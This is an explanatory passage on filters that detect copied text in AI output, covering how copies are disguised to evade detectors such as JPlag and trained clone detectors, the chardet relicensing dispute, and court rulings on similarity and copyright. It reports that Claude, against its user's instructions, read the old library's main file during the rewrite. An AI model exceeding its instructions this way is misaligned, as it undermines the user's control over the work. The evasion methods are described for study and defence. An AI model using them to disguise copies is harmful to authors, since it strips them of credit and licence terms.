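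A list of permitted texts is more precise. An operator could exempt the standard open-source licences, since only a few dozen are in wide use. But somebody has to maintain the list, and an exempt text can still cause harm in the wrong place. In the discussion of mccoyb's complaint, for example, another user says Claude's coding assistant once tried to add an open-source licence to a private company's code.

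The filter could also ignore passages that the user supplied in the prompt, which would help people who want a summary of their own lease. An exemption like this might also explain why Claude could write the GPL after mccoyb pasted it in, though Anthropic does not describe how its filter works. Someone could then paste in a pirated chapter and have the model reproduce it, but that person would already have the text.

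### Showing the source instead of blocking

Labelling a match instead of blocking it makes a false positive less harmful, though it doesn't make the filter more accurate. The user still gets the answer and can ignore an irrelevant source. When GitHub introduced code references, it said that developers could decide whether to credit anyone, and whom, or use the original library instead of copying from it.

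False matches mainly waste the user's attention. Albert Ziegler, who ran GitHub's 2021 study, estimated that the study's filter would have found a little more than one match per developer per week, and that about 17% of these would be recitations, or about five irrelevant notices for each useful one. One notice a week is hardly a burden, but a stricter filter would produce more, and people might stop reading them.

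Labelling also leaves real copies in the output, so it depends on users to act on the notice. It makes little sense for private data or instructions for causing harm, because the damage may be done once the user has seen the answer.

### Appeals

Appeals can correct false positives, but they take reviewers' time and leave users waiting. The Colombian user's cartoon was offline for about a month. Restoring one post also achieves little if the faulty entry stays in the collection.

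Meta's response to the board, in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, describes several ways to connect appeals to the banks. One is an "appeals circuit breaker", which suspends an entry until somebody reviews it if a small number of appeals succeed and these are a reasonable share of the total. With 210 successes in 215 appeals, the cartoon should have triggered it early on. Reviewers can also move harmless images to an "ignore" bank, which prevents further removals. Some teams pick out entries with many appeals within 48 hours.

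However, Meta declined the board's recommendation to publish error rates for its banks. It argued that figures for individual banks could be confusing without context, since later steps sometimes correct a bank's mistakes. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the new procedures work.

Appeals also reveal mostly one kind of filter mistake. Users complain when a filter blocks their own work, but they have little reason to report a copy that it let through, and the original author may never see it. An operator who adjusted the threshold using appeals alone would keep finding reasons to loosen it but almost none to tighten it. To find the copies that the filter missed, the operator would also have to check a random sample of the outputs that passed.

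## What happens when people use the gap on purpose?

When a model's near-copy gets past a filter, it is usually by accident. A person can do this deliberately by working out which differences the filter's similarity measure counts, then introducing those differences while keeping what a reader would recognise. Changing the names may be enough if the measure counts them, but otherwise the person has to change something else. Every measure has this weakness, because one that counted no differences would match everything.

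People do this for different reasons. Some, such as a student who hands in a classmate's program, want to hide that they copied. Some want to get past a block they think is a mistake. Others rewrite a program to avoid its licence, and may say so openly. In each case the resulting text no longer matches, so a filter cannot tell these people apart, although its operator would probably want to treat them differently.

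### Student plagiarism and JPlag

The contest between copiers and detectors has gone on longest in programming courses. A class of 50 students produces 1,225 pairs of programs, too many to compare by hand, so teachers use software to pick out suspicious pairs. JPlag, a widely used detector, turns each program into tokens that leave out the names. It then tries to cover one program with runs of tokens from the other (*Evaluating the robustness of source code plagiarism detection tools*, 2021). The more of the program it can cover, the more suspicious it rates the pair.

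JPlag ignores runs of matching code below a minimum length, so a copier can lower the score by breaking long runs into short ones. Sağlam and Schmid (2025) point out in *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* that all attacks on such detectors rely on this, whether a student, a simple program or a language model makes the changes. Automatic tools have made it unsafe to assume, as teachers used to, that disguising a copy well enough takes more effort than doing the assignment. In one set of student tic-tac-toe programs, a tool that inserted useless code cut the median similarity between copy and original to 5.3%, slightly less than the median for programs that students wrote independently.

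Sağlam and colleagues developed two defences in earlier work. The first normalises each program before the comparison. It works out which parts of the code depend on which others, removes parts that have no effect, and puts the rest in a standard order. If somebody added the line `x = 3` to the postage function `fee` and never used `x`, normalisation would delete that line. It would keep the line that rounds the weight, because the result depends on it.

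The second defence, applied after the comparison, joins neighbouring matches separated by a small gap and repeats this until no more can be joined. Ahmed and colleagues did much the same with passages from books. The method does not depend on what is in the gap, so it can also help against disguises its designers did not foresee.

Sağlam and Schmid tested both defences on six sets of student programs. They measured how far the median similarity of copies to their originals exceeded the median similarity of unrelated programs. The ranges below, in percentage points, cover the sets on which they tried each disguise:

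| Disguise | JPlag alone | JPlag with both defences |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted code, Java | −1 to 20 | 80 to 93 |
| Inserted code, C++ | 7 to 10 | 61 to 62 |
| Automatic refactoring, Java | 8 to 19 | 17 to 35 |
| Rewriting by GPT-4, Java and C++ | 10 to 67 | 7 to 76 |

Detection recovered almost completely against inserted code. Normalisation did nothing against refactoring, but joining matches on its own widened the difference by up to 22 points. The gain against GPT-4 was at most 19 points, and in one C++ set the difference shrank slightly. GPT-4 made a much wider range of changes than the other tools, even when the prompt stayed the same. But for three programs of more than 300 lines, it never produced a valid disguised version in over 50 attempts. Current models are far better at programming, so these results probably understate how well a student could disguise a copy today.

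The defences also raised the median similarity of unrelated programs by 0.9 to 6.8 points. Sağlam and Schmid consider this negligible, which seems fair for a teacher who reads a ranked list of pairs and makes the final decision. It is less reassuring for a provenance filter that searches millions of files and acts on the highest score it finds, because the median is a poor guide to the highest scores.

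Neither defence is meant to catch a program rewritten from scratch. Sağlam and Schmid warn against trying, because a detector that caught such programs could also match independent solutions and penalise honest students.

### Should the rule be public?

A fixed, public rule is easier to get around because a copier can test against it in private, changing the copy and checking the score until it passes. With a secret rule, they have to guess or send their attempts to the real service, where the operator may notice. If the rule changes from time to time, a copy that passes today may fail next month.

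Sağlam and Schmid measured how long this kind of testing takes. They had an automatic tool keep altering 20 small C++ programs until JPlag's similarity score fell to 25%. The median times for the two sets of programs were 24 and 48 minutes against plain JPlag, and 110 and 190 minutes with both defences on. They argue that this makes cheating more tedious than doing the assignment, but most of that is computing time, and a student could leave the tool running overnight. The growth in the programs is probably a better deterrent. The tool roughly doubled their length without the defences, but with both on, the median program became more than four times as long as the original, which a teacher would easily notice.

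Keeping a detector's code secret may not protect it much, and it makes the detector harder for outsiders to improve. The plagiarism service MOSS is closed source, yet inserted code lowered its scores too. Sağlam and Schmid could not add their defences to MOSS because they did not have its code. JPlag's code is public, so outsiders could find the weakness, repair it and measure the result.

Honest users also benefit from a published rule. A student can see why two programs matched and challenge the result, and a company can check its own code before a release. Tim Davis had no such rule to check Copilot's suggestion against. An operator could publish its definition of a match and its error rates but keep some additional checks secret. Sağlam and Schmid recommend similar layers, with specific defences against known disguises and general defences against new ones.

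### Changing code to fool a trained model

JPlag's designers could see what needed repair by reading their own rule, but a trained clone detector has no written rule, so researchers have to change some code and see what happens. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested 14 detectors this way in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, using BigCloneBench, OJClone and a collection of solutions from the Google Code Jam contest.

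They altered one program in each pair without changing its behaviour, using up to 51 kinds of change, such as renaming variables or writing a loop in another form. To check this, they ran 1,165 altered contest and exercise programs alongside the originals and found no difference on any input they tried. They could not run the BigCloneBench methods, which are fragments of larger programs, so they checked only that the syntax was valid.

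The researchers counted 25 combinations of a trained detector and a benchmark in which F1 was above 0.90 on the original code. In 21 of them, it fell by at least 0.10 when they applied all the kinds of change together. Here are some of the results:

| Detector | Code Jam, before and after | OJClone, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.94, 0.20 | 1.00, 0.53 |
| ASTNN | 0.93, 0.29 | 0.97, 0.74 |
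| xASTNN | 0.93, 0.16 | 0.99, 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prompted | 0.99, 0.73 | 0.94, 0.92 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, prompted | 0.98, 0.58 | 0.97, 0.83 |
| Jev, prompted | 1.00, 0.91 | 0.94, 0.92 |

On the altered Code Jam code, the three trained detectors in the table scored below the roughly 0.33 that would come from flagging every pair as a clone. The prompted models, which had no specific training in finding clones, held up better on Code Jam and mostly on OJClone. On BigCloneBench, the three trained detectors scored only 0.30 to 0.41 even before the code was altered, possibly in part because many of the benchmark's labels are wrong.

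Some detectors missed clones, and others labelled almost every pair as clones. CodeBERT recognised all 21 clones of one contest program, but none after Xu and colleagues renamed the program's variables. On BigCloneBench, ASTNN wrongly labelled 98.6% of the non-clone pairs as clones. A filter built on ASTNN could therefore block original code because of how someone wrote it.

Moving the threshold did not solve the problem. On Code Jam, Xu and colleagues could examine the scores of eight trained detectors. For seven of them, even the best possible threshold, chosen using the correct answers, gave an F1 of only 0.33 to 0.35, because the scores of clones and other pairs had become too mixed for any threshold to separate. Jev was an exception, since a better threshold would have raised its F1 on the altered code in BigCloneBench from 0.38 to 0.78.

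Xu and colleagues chose the changes without looking at the detectors' outputs. Someone who could query a detector could keep only the changes that worked, so these figures are not the worst case. But applying every kind of change at once is a severe test, and some detectors lost much less when the researchers used only 11 kinds.

An operator also can't learn much from testing one kind of change. Xu and colleagues rewrote the same loops in two ways, and CodeBERT's F1 fell by about 0.01 each time, but the two rewrites caused errors on largely different pairs. The researchers suggest training detectors on altered programs, then testing them with kinds of change that were not in the training data. Otherwise, a detector might learn to handle only the kinds of change it was trained on.

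### Getting around a mistaken block

The programmer who considered having an editor reword a blocked licence file had nothing to hide. A filter that was better at detecting disguised text would make matters worse for this programmer, because it would block the reworded licence too and the project would still lack the file it needed.

The more original or permitted work a filter blocks, the more people have a good reason to look for ways around it. They may share what they find, and the same methods will work for somebody who is hiding a copy. Exempting standard licences and text from the user's own prompt leaves fewer people with an innocent reason to get around the filter, which makes deliberate rewording stronger evidence that someone is hiding a copy.

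### The chardet rewrite

The best-known dispute about rewriting code to change its licence concerns chardet, a Python library that detects a text's character encoding. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, which requires modified versions to keep the same licence. Dan Blanchard has maintained it since 2012. According to Meeker's *The Chardet Controversy*, Blanchard released version 7.0.0 on March 2, 2026, under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use if the copyright notice stays in place.

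Claude wrote the new version in five days under Blanchard's direction. In *chardet rewrite controversy*, Blanchard says he wanted to drop the LGPL, which had kept chardet out of Python's standard library, and to make chardet faster and more accurate.

Two days after the release, Pilgrim objected in a post titled "No right to relicense this project", which Willison (2026) quotes in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*. Pilgrim argued that calling the release a "complete rewrite" was irrelevant because the maintainers had had "ample exposure" to the original code, so this was not a clean-room implementation. In a clean-room implementation, one team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the original writes the new code. Pilgrim also wrote that adding "a fancy code generator" gave the maintainers no additional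 rights.

Blanchard accepted that there had been no such separation, but replied that a clean room is only a means of making sure that the new code is independent, which he could measure directly. He first reported a maximum similarity of 1.29% with the previous release. His later account gives these figures from JPlag 6.3.0:

| Versions compared | Average similarity | Maximum similarity |
|---|---|---|
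| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% |

The 0.04% is less impressive than it sounds because the two versions differ so much in length. JPlag's average divides the matching tokens by the average length of the two programs, while its maximum divides them by the length of the shorter one. Version 6.0.0 has about 293,000 lines, mostly generated data, and version 7.0.0 has about 4,000. Even if Claude had copied every line of 7.0.0 from 6.0.0, the average would have been only about 3%. The second row shows the same effect. Version 6.0.0 kept the old detection code, and Blanchard himself calls it a derivative, but its average similarity to 5.2.0 is just 3.30%.

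The maximum of 1.30% is good evidence, though. It is far below the median similarities of 20% to 67% that JPlag gave to GPT-4's disguised copies of student programs. The matches between 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 total 47 tokens in three places. Two are routine code for loading other files and reading commands, and the third matches a list of language codes with unrelated settings. Git, which records who wrote each line, attributes no line of 7.0.0 to Pilgrim.

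A low score shows that the two programs share little text or token structure, but one may still derive from the other. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) gives the example of a language model translating chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language. The similarity would be quite low, but most people would agree that the translation derives from the original.

Claude also had ways to learn from the old code. Blanchard says that chardet was in Claude's training data, and that Claude could describe the library's design from memory in detail, with some mistakes. He told Claude to consult a few old files that he had mostly written himself. Against his instructions, it also read the old version's main file in full, after the new detection code was finished. Git attributes 510 of the old file's 567 lines to Blanchard and 32 to Pilgrim. Outsiders know about these sessions because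 Blanchard published the records.

The new library's very different design supports Blanchard's case. The old library ran many small detectors side by side, each keeping its own running score. The new one passes the text through 12 steps that either give an answer or narrow down the candidates. Willison also quotes Richard Fontana, an author of the current LGPL, who saw no basis for requiring the new library to use that licence because, as far as he knew, nobody had identified any protected expression carried over from the old versions.

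Pilgrim and Blanchard are partly answering different questions. Pilgrim objects to how the code was produced, and no similarity score can refute that objection. On the question of how much of the original survives, Blanchard's figures are strong evidence, but they need to be accompanied by a comparison of the two designs. It is for courts to decide which question matters legally.

Blanchard also compared chardet 7 only with old versions of chardet, so the figures could not have revealed whether it used ideas from other libraries. According to the documentation of charset-normalizer, a rival library, chardet 7 uses some of charset-normalizer's main ideas without acknowledgment, including a method of comparing encodings "with the same algorithm and threshold".

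Clean-room rewrites are much older than AI, but they used to take teams of engineers weeks or months. That effort discouraged people from evading licences, just as the tedium of disguising a program discouraged students from cheating in programming courses. Corbet expects more people to try such rewrites if chardet's new licence stands, and Blanchard calls the concern legitimate.

Blanchard named the original and kept a record of the process, but others have used AI to hide where their code came from. In November 2026, Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) reported that Asahi Linux, which makes Linux run on Apple's newer computers, was switching from the MIT licence to the GPL. *Проект Asahi Linux меняет лицензию с MIT на GPL* (2026), a Russian news report, says that some makers of commercial clones had published work based on Asahi's code without credit, or rewritten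 the code with AI tools to hide the borrowing. The GPL sets stricter conditions for reuse, but it does not make disguised copies easier to recognise.

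## Where do courts draw the line between a copy and a new work?

Courts consider both questions that divided Pilgrim and Blanchard: how a work was made and how much of an earlier work survives in it. How much weight each gets depends on the legal claim. An author who sues for copyright infringement has to prove something different from an author who complains about a missing copyright notice, or a politician who wants repeats of an insult taken down. None of these claims depends on a similarity score or a fixed percentage.

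### Substantial similarity

To win a copyright infringement case in the United States, an author must prove that the defendant copied the work and took enough protected expression to make the two works "substantially similar". Direct evidence of copying is rare, so courts usually infer it from the defendant's access to the original and from similarities that are hard to explain otherwise. Someone who writes the same thing independently does not infringe, and a provenance filter that finds similarities cannot rule out this possibility.

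Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. The US Copyright Act also excludes any "procedure, process, system" or "method of operation". Much of what is compared when testing how programs behave is therefore unprotected, because two programs that give the same results may share only a method. Running the code may be the best way to find disguised copies of the kind Meeus and colleagues studied, but a filter that blocked every program that behaves the same way would also block rewrites that copyright law allows.

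Copying isn't automatically legal because the copied part is short. The choreographer Kyle Hanagami sued Epic Games over a dance in its video game Fortnite, and a district court dismissed the case partly because the copied steps were "short" and a "small component" of the whole work. In *Hanagami v. Epic Games, Inc*, Judge Paez's opinion for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that this was an error. A filter's operator may have good practical reasons to ignore matches under 150 characters, but a court could still consider them.

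Shared themes, shared facts and abstract similarities will not support an infringement claim, according to IP Update's *Top Gun and all that jazz*, a commentary on two recent Ninth Circuit cases. Embeddings can give two works a high similarity score because of these same features.

The Ninth Circuit's test has two parts. The extrinsic part objectively compares specific elements of the two works, and in the intrinsic part, jurors compare the works' "total concept and feel." Many other US appeals courts require judges to remove unprotected elements before any comparison. In the Ninth Circuit, the intrinsic part can settle a case without that step, according to Morgan Lewis' *Judges Criticize Ninth Circuit's Copyright Infringement Test in Concurring Opinions* (2026).

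The criticism came in a case about a tattoo that the artist Kat Von D based on Jeffrey Sedlik's photograph of the jazz musician Miles Davis. A jury found that the tattoo and the photograph were not substantially similar. The appeals court upheld the verdict in January 2026, but two concurring opinions questioned whether courts should keep the intrinsic part of the test, according to the law blog HHR Art Law. Sedlik's lawyer has since asked a larger panel of the same court to abolish that part, according to Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case*.

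A filter has no good substitute for a juror's impression of a work's "feel". An embedding may come closest, but it wasn't trained to make the comparison that jurors are told to make. Jurors' judgments are also an unstable standard for a filter to copy, because people's ratings of similarity can change when they learn how a work was made.

Even an exact copy can be lawful if it is fair use, a US exception that depends partly on the purpose of the copying. Kat Von D had also published four social media posts that reproduced Sedlik's photograph. The jury found these to be fair use, and the appeals court agreed, according to Manatt's *Ninth Circuit Inks Affirmance for Kat Von D*. A perceptual hash would probably match the photograph in those posts and miss the tattoo. The operator could not learn from those results that the posts and the tattoo were both lawful, or that the reasons were different.

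### The Altai test for software

For programs, many US courts use a more structured test from *Computer Associates v. Altai*, which the federal appeals court in New York decided in 1992. Computer Associates sold a program that scheduled jobs on mainframe computers. One component, Adapter, let the program work with different operating systems. A programmer who moved to a rival, Altai, took Adapter's source code and used it in Altai's product, where it made up about 30% of the equivalent component.

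Altai's managers said they learned of this only when Computer Associates sued. They then had programmers who had not seen Adapter rewrite the copied parts. Altai had to pay damages for the first version. The rewritten version's code was different, so the appeals court had to decide whether it still infringed by keeping too much of Adapter's structure.

The court's method has three steps: abstraction, filtration and comparison.

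In the first step, the court describes the original program at several levels, from its individual instructions to its modules and how they fit together to its overall purpose. The instructions can be protected expression, while the purpose is only an idea. Most filters compare at a single level, such as tokens or syntax trees. An operator could run several measures, but none of them would show which levels count as expression and which as ideas.

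The second step removes everything that copyright does not protect:

- parts that efficiency dictates, because a programmer has few good ways to do the job
- parts that outside conditions dictate, such as the computer's specifications, compatibility with other programs, or common programming practice
- parts that are already in the public domain

Normalisation in a filter resembles the court's filtration but removes different things. It usually discards comments, although a programmer can word a comment in many ways and copyright may well protect the wording. It keeps loops and conditions, even though the task may dictate them. In the postage function `fee`, the task requires a comparison with 10 and a choice between two prices. The court's filtration would leave little or nothing to compare, but a filter that replaced names and values would still find a perfect match with the renamed version.

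An operator can imitate part of this step by exempting common material and anything the programming language requires, although common code is not always free to use. It is harder to tell whether efficiency required a particular design, because the operator would have to know what other designs were possible.

In the third step, the court compares what is left, which it calls the "golden nugget", with the defendant's program. It considers whether the defendant copied any of this material and how important the copied part is to the original program as a whole. Containment measures how much of a program reappears in an output, not how important that part is. Twenty lines that hold a program's most original design could matter more than a thousand lines of menus.

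Altai won on the rewritten version. Hardly any of its code matched Adapter's, and the court attributed the remaining similarities to functional demands, public domain material or an organisation too simple and obvious to matter much. A text measure would probably have separated the two versions correctly. The measure would have been much less useful if Altai had copied an elaborate and unusual design in entirely new code, because a low similarity score would not have shown that the design was new.

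The Altai case does not settle the chardet dispute. Altai's second team had never seen Adapter, whereas Claude had chardet in its training data and read one of its main files. A court applying the Altai test would also have to identify which parts of the old library were protected before deciding whether any survived in the new one.

### Doe v. GitHub

Programmers who publish open-source code often care more about credit than about copying. The best-known lawsuit over Copilot is about credit and relies on a different law.

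Section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998, protects "copyright management information", such as an author's name, a copyright notice and the terms of a licence. According to *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026), Congress wanted people who found a work online to know its terms. The law forbids anyone to intentionally remove or alter this information, or to distribute copies knowing that someone has removed it without permission. A person breaks the law only if they also have reason to know that this will help or hide an infringement.

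A group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2022, alleging that Copilot reproduced their code without the names, notices and licences that came with it. In 2024 the judge dismissed their main claims, which were brought under the DMCA. Those claims were about the missing information, but *Copyright Claim Fails in GitHub Case* calls them "claims of copyright infringement". By the time of the appeal, the case contained one DMCA claim and two claims for breach of contract, and none for copyright infringement.

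#### The requirement of identical copies

In June 2024, Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the programmers' DMCA claims in *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. He ruled that the DMCA's section on copyright management information applies only to identical copies, and that the programmers had not plausibly alleged any, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024). The programmers had described outputs that were "near-identical" and differed from their code only in ways that did not affect its meaning.

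This is the strictest standard of sameness in these cases. If a model reproduced a thousand lines but changed one variable name, the result would not meet it. The programmers' lawyers, Saveri, Young and colleagues (2025), made this their main objection in *Appellants' Opening Brief*. They argued that anyone could strip an author's name "with impunity" after one cosmetic change. They also pointed out that the section contains no identity requirement, and cited federal courts in Arizona, Texas and Washington, D.C., that had refused to add one.

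GitHub and Microsoft's *Response Brief for Defendants-Appellees GitHub, Inc. and Microsoft Corporation* (2025) defends the rule in a softer form, saying it does not require a "dead-literal match" in every case. The brief treats a difference between two works as evidence of how the second was made. If somebody copies a photograph and crops out the photographer's name, the rest of the picture will normally be identical. If the picture differs throughout, it is probably a new version that never had the name on it.

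That argument works well for files that people copy but less well for language models, which can reproduce a memorised passage with small accidental changes. A few changed tokens are weak evidence that the model did more than recite. The companies' stronger point was that a model writes its output token by token and does not start from a file with a notice at the top.

GitHub and Microsoft also argued that the programmers had no right to sue, because they had got even short variations of their code only by typing it "character-for-character as a prompt".

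#### What the Ninth Circuit decided

The Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* on September 16, 2026. Judge Miller (2026) first rejected the companies' argument that the programmers could not sue. The programmers could bring the case because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce their code without credit.

But the court held that this would not violate section 1202(b). By the programmers' own account, Copilot does not "remove or alter" information from a copy of an existing work, because it creates new works that never contained the information.

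The programmers had asked the court to decide whether the section requires identical copies, but the court's answer depended on whether copyright management information (CMI) had been removed. A plaintiff must allege that the defendant "removed or altered CMI from copies of existing protected works", in a passage quoted by CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026). Pointing to a similar work that lacks CMI is not enough without facts that show its removal.

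CCIA, a technology industry association that filed a brief supporting the companies, acknowledges two limits to their victory. Under the ruling, a work does not automatically escape liability just because it is substantially similar to the original rather than identical, and similarities can still be circumstantial evidence that somebody removed the information. Neither would be true if the ruling strictly required the works to be identical, so it should not be read as requiring that.

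An identical copy also does not seem to be enough to establish removal. The opinion notes the programmers' allegation that Copilot sometimes produces "identical copies" of code from its training data, but still finds no removal. If that reading is right, neither a high nor a low similarity score can decide this kind of claim.

Here, "new work" describes only how Copilot produced the text. It does not mean that the text is original or that a programmer who uses it is legally safe. If Copilot reproduced a long function word for word, the function's author could still sue for copyright infringement, and a court would have to consider questions this case did not raise, including substantial similarity and fair use.

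The court also did not decide whether the companies had stripped notices from the programmers' code when preparing the training data. The programmers made this argument on appeal, but the court declined to consider it because it came too late. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, the programmers had not given enough notice that they wanted to pursue it. An output filter would be irrelevant to that claim, since the alleged removal happened before Copilot produced any output.

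The appeal did not include the contract claims. Those claims concern the licences, so a filter that shows a source's licence can help users comply with it, whatever section 1202(b) requires.

The ruling may also apply less easily to coding agents. An agent can open a file from a public repository, copy a function into the user's project and leave out the notice at the top. Unlike the Copilot outputs in the lawsuit, that function would come from an existing copy that did contain the notice. Its similarity score could be the same as that of a function the model reproduced from memory, so an operator would need a record of which files the agent had opened to tell the two apart.

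A day after the decision, Anthropic cited it in a lawsuit by music publishers, who say that Claude's training and output infringed the copyright in 499 song lyrics. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026), Anthropic used the ruling against the publishers' claim about copyright information. It answers the separate infringement claim partly by arguing that users are the ones who cause Claude to output lyrics.

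### Song lyrics in GEMA v OpenAI

A year earlier, in November 2025, the Regional Court in Munich had rejected a similar argument about users. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, and the court ruled largely in GEMA's favour.

ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics in response to simple requests, such as a request for the words of a song. OpenAI argued that its users were responsible for the outputs. The court held OpenAI responsible because the company had chosen the training data and trained the models, and the users' prompts had contributed little to the content.

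Some of the outputs contained altered or invented lines, but the original elements of the lyrics remained recognisable, which was what mattered to the court. A filter that blocked only exact copies of whole lyrics would therefore miss outputs that infringe by this standard. The method Ahmed and colleagues used for books, which joins matching runs across small gaps, would fit better. However, their 100-word minimum is far too long for a chorus, and there is still no numerical threshold for "recognisable".

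A filter for lyrics would have to catch short matches. In *Infopaq* (2009), the EU Court of Justice held that an extract of eleven words can be a reproduction if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation. Microsoft's filter for lyrics happens to start just above that length, but the court did not make eleven words a threshold. The most distinctive line of a song may be shorter than an ordinary twenty-word sentence that contains nothing original.

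To decide where the outputs came from, the Munich court also compared them with the lyrics in the training data. It concluded that the texts were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. Researchers reason the same way about memorisation, but the court had to decide only about these songs, so it did not need a general minimum length.

The court held that the lyrics were also reproduced inside the models. A model stores them only as numbers that determine the probability of each token, but the court still counted this as reproduction because anyone could recover the words with a simple prompt. Germany's exception for text and data mining did not protect OpenAI, because it covers copies made to analyse works, and the court did not consider permanent memorisation to be part of such analysis.

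By that reasoning, even a perfect output filter would solve only part of OpenAI's problem, because it could keep users from seeing the lyrics but would not remove the copy inside the model. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling, which could still be appealed when the court announced it.

### "Equivalent" posts in Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook

The EU Court of Justice has come closer than any of these courts to writing a rule for a filter. It did so in a case that began in 2016, when a Facebook user shared an article about the Austrian Green politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek with a comment that called her, among other things, a corrupt oaf. Austrian courts found the comment unlawful and then had to decide whether Facebook must also remove other posts with the same message.

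EU law forbids countries from requiring hosting services to monitor everything they store. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (2019), the Court of Justice held that a national court may still order a host to remove posts identical to one that a court has found unlawful, whoever published them. It may also order the host to remove "equivalent" posts, because otherwise a user could avoid the order by changing a few words, and the person concerned would have to go back to court each time.

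An equivalent post must convey essentially the same message and contain elements that the order specifies, such as the person's name. The differences in wording must also be small enough that the host does not have to assess the content independently. The court expected that hosts could use automated search tools to find such posts.

Suppose a court has banned the false claim "Anna Berg took bribes" about an invented politician. Here is how four other posts might fare:

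| Post | Likely result under the EU standard | Problem for a filter |
|---|---|---|
| "Anna Berg accepted bribes" | Equivalent | An exact match would miss it |
| "Anna Berg never took bribes" | Not equivalent | It shares almost all the words |
| "That Berg woman is on the take" | Perhaps equivalent, depending on the order | It lacks the full name and most of the words |
| "Ask Anna Berg who paid for her kitchen" | Probably outside the order | Someone would have to judge what it implies |

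A measure of shared words would rate the second post, which denies the claim, as a closer match than the third, which repeats it. The standard therefore requires some measure of meaning and an exact check for the specified elements. An operator could use a language model to compare the messages, but a model that gives different answers on different runs is hard to reconcile with a rule limited to cases that need no independent assessment. That limit favours leaving the post up in uncertain cases.

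A safety filter with a list of known harmful items could use a similar rule, with each entry listing the elements that a match must contain. That would not correct a bad entry, like the police cartoon in Meta's bank, but it would limit which other posts the entry could remove. The judgment applies to services that host users' posts, and the court did not consider whether a company could be ordered to filter what its own model writes. Because the court was interpreting limits that protect hosts, a court might demand more of a company that generates the content.
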